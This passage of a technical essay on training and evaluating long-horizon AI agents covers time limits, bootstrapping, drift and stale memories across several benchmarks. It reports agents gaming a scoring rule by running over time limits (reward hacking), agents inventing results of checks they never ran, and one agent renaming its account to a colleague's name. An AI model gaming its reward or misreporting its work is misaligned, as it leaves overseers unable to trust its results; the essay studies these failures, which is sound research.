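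Another option is to score partial work, as Alibaba does when the agent itself runs out of time, but the score still measures only what the agent achieved by the deadline. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test that gives partial credit after 90 minutes, acknowledges that its rankings partly reflect how quickly models accumulate reward. A developer could also deduct points for leftover database copies or unanswered warnings, but would have to know in advance which leftovers will matter.

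### Discarding runs that reach the limit

A developer who does not want to punish an agent for being slow can leave truncated runs out of the update. In group-relative training, these runs can still count as zeros in the group mean, or they can be left out of the mean too. Suppose three of eight runs pass, three fail and two reach the time limit. If the truncated runs count as zeros, the mean is 0.375 and each passing run has an advantage of 0.625. If they are left out, the mean is 0.5 and the advantage is 0.5. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) and *ScienceIDE* (2026), which train research and scientific coding agents, both keep truncated runs in the mean.

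Both methods penalize wrong answers but not attempts that run out of time. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* compares the two. When the developers left truncated answers out of the mean, accuracy among finished answers rose, but the model ran over the limit more and more often and its overall training score fell. They considered this a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring rule. Keeping truncated answers in the mean reduced the problem. Neither method improved accuracy at 32,000 tokens, so the developers went back to counting truncated answers as failures.

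Discarding has worked better for at least one coding agent. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) excludes from training any attempt that reaches the maximum context, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute time-out. The developers wanted to reward only attempts in which the agent deliberately submits its work, because an agent can stumble on a correct fix, fail to notice and then damage other files. In their comparison, the rule prevented or delayed a collapse in training. The average number of steps per attempt rose during training, so discarding the longest runs doesn't necessarily teach an agent to take fewer steps.

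A time limit removes the longest runs from the data, and these may be the ones in which something went wrong and the agent dealt with it. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes, the limit is 120 minutes, and repairing a failed payment service takes another 40. An agent that makes the repair needs 140 minutes, so the system discards its run. An agent that ignores the failure finishes on time and gets a score. The training data would then contain only runs in which the agent ignored the failure.

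### Estimating the reward still to come

A value model makes it possible to give an unfinished run credit for what it would probably have earned later. If the model estimates a 70 percent chance that the agent would have passed the tests, the system can use 0.7 in place of the missing reward. Estimating a return partly from such predictions is called bootstrapping. Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping at time limits, and name the method partial-episode bootstrapping. The value model's training target after one step is

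$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task has really ended,} \\ r + \gamma \hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit,} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and $\hat v(s')$ is the estimated value of the state the agent has reached. *T2SPO* (2026) applies the same rule to language-model agents.

Bootstrapping is appropriate if the limit exists only in training. If the agent will face the same deadline in use, Pardo and colleagues recommend time-awareness, which means telling the agent how much time remains. Without that information, a situation with enough time left to reach a goal can look identical to one with too little, and the agent's value estimates become an average of the two.

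"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" compared three agents in a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move cost 1 point and an episode lasted three steps. An ordinary agent always went towards the nearest goal, even if it couldn't get there in time. A time-aware agent stayed put when both goals were out of reach. An agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping went for the more valuable goal, which is the best choice if it can keep walking after the three steps.

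Bootstrapping also enabled Hopper to hop for at least a million steps after training in episodes of only 200, but a hopping robot goes through much the same positions at step 100,000 as at step 100. Pardo and colleagues caution that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, and that short episodes from a fixed starting point may not explore enough to produce them. They suggest varying the starting states. A value model trained only on nearly empty disks has no data showing that a full disk stops the backup, so its estimate at the time limit would leave out the failure that the developer wanted to include.

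ByteDance's *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids part of this difficulty by cutting off answers only temporarily. The model writes up to 8,000 tokens of a mathematical answer before each update and continues unfinished answers afterward, up to a total of 24,000 tokens. The update uses the value one token before the cut as the value at the cut. The value model trains only on finished answers, so its predictions are based on real outcomes. The method matched ordinary PPO on a mathematics competition in 60 percent less time. It shortens the wait between updates, but the final limit still determines which outcomes the value model can learn from.

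Group-relative training has no value model, so it can't bootstrap, and the other attempts in the group don't provide a substitute. If three of seven finished attempts passed, 3/7 is a reasonable estimate for a new attempt, but not for an eighth that has already found the bug and is halfway through fixing it. The system could continue the eighth attempt several times and average the results, but those continuations would run past the limit. *GEM* (2025), a collection of training environments for agents, points out that sampling several continuations from every turn would make the number of runs grow exponentially.

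A value model, or critic, may be worth adding for other reasons. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well without one. In the paper's tests with command-line agents, training with a critic beat group-relative training by up to 5.9 points when each update used 128 or 512 attempts. At 2,048 attempts the methods tied. But the paper's formulas set the value after the last step to zero, so the results show how a critic helps within an episode, not how well it predicts what comes after a time limit.

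### Random events and slow accumulation

Some obstacles can occur in short episodes even if they are rare. Suppose that an outside service fails at random, once a week on average, and that a failure is equally likely in any hour. A week has 168 hours, so the chance that a two-hour episode contains at least one failure is

$$1 - e^{-2/168} \approx 0.012.$$

Only 1.2 percent of episodes contain a failure, but that is still about 1,180 in 100,000. The earlier example based on Alibaba's settings had 24,576 attempts in a training run. If each attempt lasted two hours, about 290 would contain a failure.

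Suppose each episode starts with an empty disk, and the agent's work fills 1 percent of it an hour. The disk would be full after 100 hours, but a two-hour episode ends with it 2 percent full, so it never fills no matter how many of these episodes the developer runs. The table compares three episode lengths, each with a total running time of 200,000 hours.

| Episode length | Number of episodes | Episodes with a service failure | Episodes with a full disk |
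|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 100,000 | About 1,180 | 0 |
| 1 day | 8,333 | About 1,110 | 0 |
| 1 week | 1,190 | About 750 | 1,190 |

Short episodes are at least as good as long ones for training on the random failure. The average number of failures is about 1,190 in every row, but in week-long episodes several may occur in the same run. The disk fills up only in episodes of at least 100 hours, unless the developer starts some episodes with the disk already nearly full.

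The figures for random failures assume that the sandbox can produce them. If it has no connection to the service and no simulated replacement, these failures never occur, whatever the episode length. In group-relative training with groups of 16 two-hour attempts, there is a 17 percent chance that at least one attempt in a group encounters a failure. When this happens, usually only one attempt is affected. That attempt may get a lower score through bad luck, and the update then discourages whatever the agent did in it. A developer can avoid this by triggering the same failure at the same moment in all 16 attempts.

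An event can also occur during an episode but have consequences only after it ends. Suppose the failed service leads to customer complaints 90 minutes later, and only the complaints lower the score. The complaints arrive before the episode ends only if the service fails in the first half hour, which happens in about 300 of the 100,000 episodes. If complaints take three hours, they never arrive in time. The agent still encounters about 1,180 failures, but fixing them doesn't improve its score. If repairs take time away from the main task, the agent may learn to ignore failures, which is worse than never having seen one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, notes that distant consequences make it harder to learn from both final scores and value estimates.

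### Where the distinction blurs

Of the four obstacles in the camera company's three-week job, changing circumstances fit the random pattern best, because a payment provider can switch off its old interface during any two-hour period. But providers usually set a date for such changes. If every episode starts from the same frozen image on the same simulated day, and the change is nine days away, no short episode will reach it, so it behaves like the full disk. If the developer varies the starting date, some short episodes will reach it, and it behaves like the service failure.

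Resources usually run out gradually, although a faulty program can fill a disk with error messages in minutes. Some resources also run out within ordinary training episodes. For example, an agent that processes a million tokens while building a repository can fill its context window several times in a few hours.

In the earlier example, the customer export relied on an assumption that took time to become false. The company grew from 430 to 510 customers in 13 days, so at a steady rate it would have passed the script's limit of 500 after about 11 days. Other assumptions can become false in a moment, for example when a colleague renames a folder. Even then, the agent has to form the belief before the change and use it afterwards, so both have to happen in the same episode unless the old script or note survives the reset.

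State drift combines both patterns. The agent can make a mistake at any step, but the damage grows as it builds more work on top. This growth depends on the number of steps, not the elapsed time, so a fast agent can drift far in two hours. *T1* (2026), a report on training command-line agents, describes a case where a configuration error caused 98.3 percent of attempts to write a full summary of the history to fail. Left with only a short fragment of the history, the agents repeated work they had already completed. Their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more of them reached the time limit. Such drift does occur in training, but if the developer discards truncated runs, the worst cases will be missing from the updates.

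## Errors that accumulate in the agent's own work

State drift often begins with a mistake that would be easy to fix early. On day 2, fixing the rounding bug that the camera company's agent missed in the refund code would have taken one more line. After day 5, a repair also meant checking the discount feature. By day 12, refunds had already been paid using the faulty code, so someone would also have to recalculate each one and contact the customers.

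The agent's notes listed the bug as fixed, so it had no reason to reread the refund code on day 5. If a customer complained on day 10, the agent would probably look for the cause somewhere else.

### Drift in the work and drift in the record

In this example the refund code was wrong, and the notes did not match the code. The code is part of the environment, along with databases, accounts and everything else the agent works on. The notes are part of the agent's record of the environment, along with its summaries and conversation history.

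An agent's work and its record of that work can each be wrong while the other is right. If the agent fails to fix a bug in the refund code but notes that the bug remains, the work is faulty but the record is accurate, and the agent can plan the repair. If compaction drops the line saying that this month's newsletter has gone out, every file is still correct, but the agent may send the newsletter again. Tests can reveal faulty code, but the agent can detect a faulty record only by comparing it with the environment.

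*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that failed because the agent kept believing it had asked a colleague, Alex Turner, a question that it had sent to someone else. The agent was working in a simulated software company and had to ask Alex where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up, then sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

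### Whether the risk rises during a run

The earlier calculation of success over 100 and 1,000 steps gave every step the same chance of failure. More generally, let $\lambda_t$ be the probability that a run fails at step $t$, given that it has not failed before. The probability of getting through $N$ steps is then

$$S_N = \prod_{t=1}^{N} (1-\lambda_t).$$

If $\lambda_t$ is always 0.01, this probability drops below one half at step 69. If drift makes later steps riskier, $\lambda_t$ grows and long runs fail more often than we would predict from short ones.

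*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes a simple model of how errors could accumulate over a run. At each step, a run without errors acquires one with probability $q$. A run with an error recovers with probability $r$, fails for good with probability $b$, and otherwise continues with the error. With illustrative values of $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$, about 11 percent of runs have not failed after 100 steps if $r = 0$, compared with about 64 percent if $r = 0.25$.

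Although the three probabilities stay constant, the risk per step rises as more of the surviving runs contain an error. Without recovery, the chance of failing at the next step is zero at the start, about 1 percent after 10 steps and nearly 3 percent after 100. With $r = 0.25$, it levels off at about 0.5 percent. In this model, a ten-step test would greatly understate the later risk for an agent that can't recover.

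Ordinary runs make it hard to tell whether real agents behave this way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures from an early coding harness in which GPT-4 eventually succeeded with 90.5 percent of its edits, but with only 57.2 percent after a failed edit. The failed edit may have caused further trouble, or the task may have been hard enough to make every attempt likely to fail. Pooling many tasks can also hide a rising risk, because runs on hard tasks tend to fail early and the surviving runs are disproportionately on easy ones. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that changes the earlier errors but keeps the task the same.

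### Errors in the model's context

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on a task that required no planning and no knowledge from outside the prompt. The model had a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn it received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Almost every model got the first turn right, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main comparison, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the total changed by the right amount, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on.

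Accuracy could fall over a long run because the growing context makes the task harder, or because the model's own mistakes lead to more mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length did affect them, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. As the share of errors increased, accuracy fell for the large models too.

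Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, in which language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, so another error becomes more likely after a history full of errors.

Qwen3 thinking models, which reason before answering, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and they did not refer back to those answers in their reasoning. This is encouraging, but an agent that maintains software can't ignore its earlier work in the same way, because its next change has to fit the existing code.

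Other remedies worked less well. Showing a model only its most recent turns improved accuracy, but keeping a running sum is unusual because the latest total contains everything the model needs. When asked to recheck their previous answer, Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of context sooner, while the thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

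To see whether the effect occurs in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs from three benchmarks. They estimate that about 20 percent of the failures in GAIA (research questions), 33 percent in WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent in ALFWorld (household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because whoever reads a description has to judge whether the agent's history led it to repeat a mistake.

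All the models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier. The closest later evidence is a 2026 study by Wilson Lee, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* summarizes. The study examined repeated runs on Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark. With the model and task held fixed, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the usual path if the previous call had done so. Task difficulty therefore can't fully explain the pattern. But an unusual call is not always a mistake, and something else in the run, such as an odd response from a tool, could have caused both departures.

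### A chain of Gmail tasks

The errors in the running-total experiment were in the conversation, but *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which errors could also remain in the environment. Its agents worked in a simulated copy of Gmail that changed only through their own actions. In one chain of steps, the agent had to create a label, rename it, and then apply it to a particular email. The browser session and the conversation continued from one step to the next. A program checked the application's state after each step, and a chain succeeded only if every step passed.

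The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to imitate successful runs by larger models. It completed 60.0 percent of one-step chains but only 6.7 percent of ten-step chains. The table compares the model's completion rates with the rates expected if each step succeeded independently 60 percent of the time. The last column shows the constant success rate per step that would produce the measured result.

| Steps in chain | Measured success | Expected at 60 percent per step | Implied success per step |
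|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60% |
| 3 | 40.0% | 21.6% | 74% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 7.8% | 72% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 76% |

The decline is steep, but no steeper than a constant risk of failure at each step would produce. From three steps to ten, a constant success rate of about 75 percent per step fits well. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the risk per step rises, but it can't rule this out because chains of different lengths contained different tasks. Other results suggest that those differences matter. In a contacts application, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 75 percent of one-step chains, 91 percent of three-step chains and 8 percent of ten-step chains.

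A better test would run each later step twice, once after the agent's own earlier work and once from a correct state the researchers had prepared. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* reports no such comparison. It attributes the decline partly to the growing history, which the agent has to search for details from earlier steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's success fell faster than DeepSeek-V3.2's, even though its context window had about eight times as much room for that history.

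### Coding tasks that build on earlier code

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made the missing comparison for software. It divided the development history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality. In the continuous version, the agent works on a single copy of the code, and each milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted the milestones it depends on. In the independent version, the agent starts each milestone from the project's correct code.

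The strongest models scored more than 80 percent on independent milestones, but the best score in the continuous version was 38.03 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. The largest drop was on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2 percent to 21.1 percent. The milestones were the same in both versions, so their difficulty can't explain the gap.

The score combines two quantities. Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision measures how far the agent's changes help rather than harm:

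$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{fixed} + 1}{\text{fixed} + \text{broken} + 1},$$

where "fixed" is the number of new tests that now pass and "broken" is the number of existing tests that no longer do. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low.

An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 existing ones. An agent that passes 15 of the new tests and breaks none of the existing ones scores 94 percent, but its score falls to 40 percent if it also breaks 45 existing tests, fewer than 1 percent of them. This standard is strict but reasonable for software that people already use.

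As the runs continued, the agents kept adding features at a nearly steady rate, but their precision stopped improving. Deng and colleagues conclude that the agents could still program but could not stop the buildup of regressions, which are changes that break something that worked before. The comparison doesn't show how much of the trouble came from the code and how much from the agent's record, because the continuous version carries both forward.

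In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents write a program from scratch and then extend it over several checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its own earlier files, but none of its earlier conversation, so any drift that carries over must be in the files.

GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8 percent of the 196 checkpoints. This measure counts an old error again at every later checkpoint until the agent repairs it. When Orlanski and colleagues left out the tests from earlier checkpoints, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 percent. Across all models, the share of checkpoints that passed the tests of core functions fell from 64.6 percent at the start of a project to 35.5 percent at the end, and the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. Later features may also be harder in themselves, but the benchmark can't measure this because it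 has no version that starts from clean code.

Drift can be visible in the code before any test fails. *SlopCodeBench* measures structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. Erosion increased in 77 percent of agent projects, compared with 53 percent of 473 human-written projects. In one project, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the program's main function until it grew from 38 lines to 240. Agents instructed to avoid bad habits wrote cleaner code at the start, but quality then generally declined at about the same rate as without the instructions. For GPT-5.5, the instructions also reduced the share of fully correct checkpoints from 14.8 to 9.2 percent.

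The evidence that regressions become more frequent during a run is weaker. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 tasks, each lasting up to 20 rounds. In each round, one agent chose the most urgent requirements from the failing tests and a second agent wrote the code. Most models avoided regressions entirely in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, but if the direction were random for each model, 12 or more would show an increase about a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the increase could occur without drift, because agents solve the easy requirements first and then use more trial and error on the hard ones. Neither agent could run tests itself, so agents in ordinary use might catch more of these regressions.

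Newer models do better on these benchmarks. In the same harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.29 percent on SWE-Milestone, and Opus 4.5 scored 25.85 percent. The newest models tested on the three benchmarks, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest available, so the gap between independent and continuous work may now be smaller.

### Where errors enter and what could catch them

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering research questions. Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest error that contributed to the final failure. In the main collection of 88 runs, this error occurred a median of 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67 percent of the run. In 42 percent of all 95 runs, the error was a bad decision by an agent that had the information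 it needed. In 26 percent, an agent made something up, such as the result of a check it had never performed.

In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88 percent of those cases, no agent acted on it. Sometimes an agent noticed a problem and changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, which then returned in another form. No response fully removed an error, which is less surprising given that the study included only failed runs. If an agent had repaired its mistake, the run would probably have succeeded and been excluded.

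The study also assessed which safeguards could have detected each error and acted on it. The table lists the five safeguards that applied to the most errors and what each might do at the camera company.

| Safeguard | At the camera company | Runs within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads unused evidence | Compares refund totals with invoices | 74% |
| Success conditions fixed at the start | Requires refunds to match invoices | 67% |
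| Checking beliefs against the environment | Runs the refund code before building on it | 43% |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | Stops repeated attempts at the same failed repair | 40% |
| Source attached to every stored fact | Requires the note "fixed" to name a test | 38% |

Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to recover in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again after being restored.

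Nobody has rerun these tasks with the safeguards in place, so the percentages are informed guesses about what might have helped. They also depend on one model's reading of the runs. In 59 percent of the runs where a comparison was possible, Claude placed the error within one step of the point human annotators marked as decisive. Some disagreement is expected, since the annotators were looking for the decisive mistake rather than the earliest one.

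### What appears within hours and what takes longer

Much of the drift appears quickly. The agent that renamed its account failed within 22 minutes. In SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5 took an average of six minutes per checkpoint, so a typical project with five or six checkpoints took about half an hour. The continuous runs in SWE-Milestone averaged between 2 and 19 hours, depending on the model and harness. The tasks in SWE-CI cover an average of 233 days of real development, but agents work through them in at most 20 rounds. All these runs involve a series of changes that depend on one another, which an agent can make in an afternoon.

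An episode as long as Alibaba's could therefore contain much of this drift, provided the repository is not reset between tasks. The developer would need to put several tasks that build on each other into one episode and make the score depend on the later ones.

It is less clear what happens over days or weeks. Deng and colleagues fitted the cumulative score after $x$ milestones with the curve

$$y = a(1-e^{-bx}),$$

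which rises towards a ceiling $a$. They project that the agents would eventually stop making progress. But a curve of this form always has a ceiling when $b$ is positive, so the projection depends partly on the choice of formula. An agent that spent some of its time cleaning up old code might follow a different curve.

Some consequences of drift take longer to appear. In a long run, an agent may compact its history repeatedly, basing each summary on the last, so "not checked" can turn into "verified" and stay that way. People outside the run also begin to rely on the faulty work. A developer can restore the refund code in seconds but can't take back hundreds of payments. In 92 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the agents did not touch any shared or outside system, so the study provides little evidence about such damage.

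The means of repairing an error can also disappear over time. Suppose the camera company keeps its last seven nightly backups, and faulty refunds begin to enter the database on day 5. On day 8 the company can still restore a backup from before the error, but by day 12 all seven backups contain it.

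## Outdated assumptions and changing circumstances

An agent's assumptions can become outdated even while it is idle, unlike state drift, which grows with the agent's own work. A three-week job includes nights, weekends and long waits for replies, and other people and systems keep making changes throughout.

### How a belief goes stale

Suppose that on day 4 the camera company's agent asks who approves large refunds and is told that Dana, the office manager, does. It writes "refunds over $300: ask Dana" in its notes. On day 9 Dana leaves, and the owner tells a staff meeting that Luis will take over approvals. On day 15 the agent sends a $450 refund request to Dana's old address. Nobody who can approve the refund sees the request, so the customer never gets the money.

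The agent recorded the answer correctly, and the note was true for five days. The error happened only because the agent stored a belief, the world changed, the agent received no signal of the change, and it acted without checking. If someone had sent the agent a summary of the meeting, it could have corrected the note on day 9.

Where an agent stores a belief affects how easily it can notice that the belief is old. In the conversation history, Dana's name appears next to the question and the date. A note often keeps the conclusion but drops the date and the source, and compaction can do the same to a message. In code, the belief is almost invisible. The newsletter script contains the number 500 but doesn't mention the assumption that the company has fewer than 500 customers. The contacts script in *No Reset* carried its limit into later tasks in the same way.

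### Sources of change

| Source | Example at the camera company | Where the agent could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Time passing | A discount code expires on day 14 | The code's expiry date |
| Other people | A colleague renames the invoice folder | The list of folders |
| Software and interfaces | The payment provider switches off an old interface | The provider's notices, or an error message |
| Revised goals | The owner now cares more about repeat customers than new ones | Only by asking, if nobody wrote it down |
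| The market | A competitor cuts its prices | Booking figures over several weeks |

An agent can set a reminder for an expiry date. Software changes often cause an error the next time the agent tries to use the old version, but some don't. For example, if a provider starts reporting amounts in cents instead of dollars, the agent's program may keep running with every amount 100 times too large. Market shifts are harder to recognize because bookings also rise and fall by chance.

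### Changes during a wait

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026), an article on software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. When stock of a part runs low, the agent gets quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. Meanwhile, the supplier may raise the price, ask a question or not answer at all.

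Suppose the supplier changes its price at random, once every 30 days on average. The chance of at least one change during the two-day approval is

$$1-e^{-2/30} \approx 0.06,$$

and during the three-week delivery it is about 50 percent.

The agent's program also has to survive restarts and network failures during the wait. Durable execution lets software recover from these by recording the result of each step that involves the outside world. After a crash, the program starts again from the beginning, but it reads the results of completed steps from the record instead of repeating them. In an example on the software blog morling.dev, a program fails at its third step, and on the second attempt it reads the first two results from a stored log.

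This keeps the purchasing agent from losing its place or having to ask the manager again for an approval it already has. But it also preserves old information, and Prakash warns that "Durable is not the same as correct". If the agent got a quote of $40 on Monday and its program crashes on Wednesday, the restarted program gets $40 from the record. That was the correct quote on Monday, but the supplier may have changed the price since.

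Cloudflare, which offers a platform for long-running agents, estimates that agents may wait hours or days for an approval and up to months for a scheduled wake-up. On its platform, saved data and schedules survive a restart, but open requests to other services don't. An agent that was checking a price when it restarted could therefore still have the old price saved but lose the reply containing the new one.

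A developer can add a step that requests a new quote after the approval. If the price has risen, the manager must approve the new price, which could take another two days. It may be better to ask the manager for a maximum price, or the supplier for a quote that stays valid for a month. Either option removes the need to know whether the price has changed, as long as it stays within the agreed terms.

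### Memories that later evidence contradicts

Sometimes the agent does receive evidence of a change, but the evidence doesn't mention the belief it affects. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 everyday scenarios. Each scenario hides two remarks in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens, and the later remark makes the earlier one out of date. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later asks for advice about a broken leg.

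The researchers asked three questions about each scenario. The first asked directly whether the old fact still held, such as whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumed the old fact was still true, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third requested something that depended on the new situation, such as a commuting plan for the week, without mentioning either remark.

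Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, averaging 55.2 percent. The table separates scenarios where both remarks concern the same fact, such as where the user lives, from those where a change in one fact affects another, as with the broken leg.

| Question to Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same fact | Related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Does the old fact still hold? | 92% | 69% |
| Request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| Request that depends on the new situation | 71% | 55% |

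The model usually identified the old fact as outdated when asked, but it often went along with requests that relied on it. Other models did much worse, with GPT-5.4 averaging 15.7 percent.

Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user who has settled into life in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in their boot during dry heat. The model is supposed to infer that the user has moved, but the user could be travelling. Such ambiguity may lower the scores for related facts, but it can't explain the difference between the three questions, which use the same scenarios.

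Chao and colleagues also examined software that stores and retrieves memories for a model. The best existing system, LightMem, retrieved the newer remark for 77.5 percent of the direct questions, but it ranked the older remark first in 88.2 percent of cases. When a new remark arrived, LightMem's search for related memories found the outdated one 60.5 percent of the time, but the system classified only 3.3 percent of these as needing an update. Most of the old memories therefore stayed in the store alongside the new ones.

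Chao and colleagues built a prototype that makes this decision when new information arrives. For each older memory it might affect, a model decides whether to keep the memory, retire it, replace it or mark the current situation as unknown. With GPT-4o-mini, the prototype averaged 68.0 percent, compared with 8.7 percent for the model alone. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false assumptions. On requests that depended on the new situation, the prototype scored 32 percent for the same fact and 43 percent for related facts, both lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores.

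*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) supports the case for updating memories early. It tested tool-using agents whose memories contained controlled shares of outdated and contradictory records. When an agent uses tools, a stale memory leads to a "confidently wrong action", such as sending a parcel to a customer's old address. Memory systems that updated a fact when a new version arrived were reliable across three agent models, while systems that stored everything and searched by similarity of meaning handled updated facts well in some runs and badly in others.

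Scores on memory tests can also depend on the model that answers the questions. *CMI-Mem* (2026) gives the example of MemoryAgentBench, a test whose tasks include discarding outdated facts. Part of the test puts false facts in memory and expects the agent to repeat them. A model that notices the conflict with its general knowledge and gives the true answer loses points, even though its memory may be working.

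### Events that arrive during a task

The remarks in STALE are already in the history when the question is asked. In *Gaia2*, by contrast, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a simulated smartphone whose contents change while they work. The phone has 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. In one task, the user is due to view a property with a friend, and the agent has to update the calendar if the friend suggests another property or time. In another, the agent has to message some colleagues, then order a taxi if nobody answers within three minutes.

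In Gaia2, the simulated clock keeps running while the model thinks. *ARE* (2025), a paper on the platform behind Gaia2, points out that *Vending-Bench* advances time only when the agent acts and delivers all new events once every simulated morning. An agent in Vending-Bench therefore can't miss a customer by thinking too long.

With its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 succeeded in 69.2 percent of tasks that required a long series of actions and 40.4 percent of tasks that required adapting to an event. It completed none of the tasks with deadlines. When the researchers stopped the clock while the model was thinking, its success rate on the deadline tasks rose to 34.4 percent, so slowness caused many of the failures. With the same change, Claude 4 Sonnet, which was faster, rose from 8.1 to 26.7 percent. These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably score higher, but any agent that thinks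 for long enough can miss a deadline.

Gaia2 also has tasks in which tools fail at random or change the input format they require. GPT-5 succeeded in 35.4 percent of these, the highest score among the models tested. A change in input format resembles the payment provider's new interface, but it happens within a single task.

A run in Gaia2 ends after at most 200 steps, so circumstances can change even within a short episode. But by default, the environment makes the agent's job easier by notifying it of every important event. Dana's replacement came with no such notification, so the agent would have had to ask.

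### Betting through a football season

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues at General Reasoning, 2026) tests agents on changes that no single message announces. An agent bets on matches in a simulation of the 2023/24 English Premier League season, which uses real results and bookmakers' odds. This season has 120 matchdays, while seasons in the benchmark generally have about 100 to 150, and an agent makes 500 to 1,000 tool calls per season.

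On each matchday the agent sees the fixtures and odds, can revise the programs it has written to predict results, and must place at least one bet, even if only for a penny. It then receives the results and detailed player statistics. If $W_t$ is the agent's money before matchday $t$, its reward is

$$r_t = \log\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t},$$

and the rewards for a season add up to the logarithm of final money divided by starting money. To maximize the expected reward on a single bet, an agent should stake the fraction

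$$f^* = \frac{bp-(1-p)}{b}$$

of its money, where $p$ is its probability of winning and $b$ is the profit on each pound staked if it wins. This rule is the Kelly criterion, after which the benchmark takes its name.

An agent that uses the formula with an outdated estimate can lose most of its money. Suppose a bet pays even money, so $b=1$, and the agent believes it has a 55 percent chance of winning. It should stake 10 percent of its money on each bet. If the belief is right, 100 such bets typically increase its money by 65 percent. If the true chance has fallen to 45 percent and the agent keeps staking 10 percent, it typically loses 78 percent of its money over 100 bets.

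Each model played the season five times. None made money on average.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only three of the 25 runs ended in profit, and six lost everything. Some losses had little to do with changing circumstances. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for the Kelly criterion but never used it, and accidentally staked 98 percent of its remaining money on one match.

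Other losses came from applying old knowledge to new circumstances. Three teams had just joined the league from the division below. One of them, Luton Town, had last played at the top level in 1992, before the match data began in 1993. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general method for dealing with such teams. In one run, GLM-5 noticed that its predictions for Luton were meaningless and stopped betting on Luton's matches, but kept betting on the other two newcomers. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly recognized that a prediction was implausible, then followed it anyway.

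In one run, GLM-5 also assumed that 25 percent of matches would end in a draw. That is close to the historical average of 97 draws in a season's 380 matches, but in 2023/24 there were only 82, or 21.6 percent. In each of three reviews of its own performance, the agent correctly blamed its losses on the fixed draw rate and an exaggerated home advantage, but it never fixed the problem.

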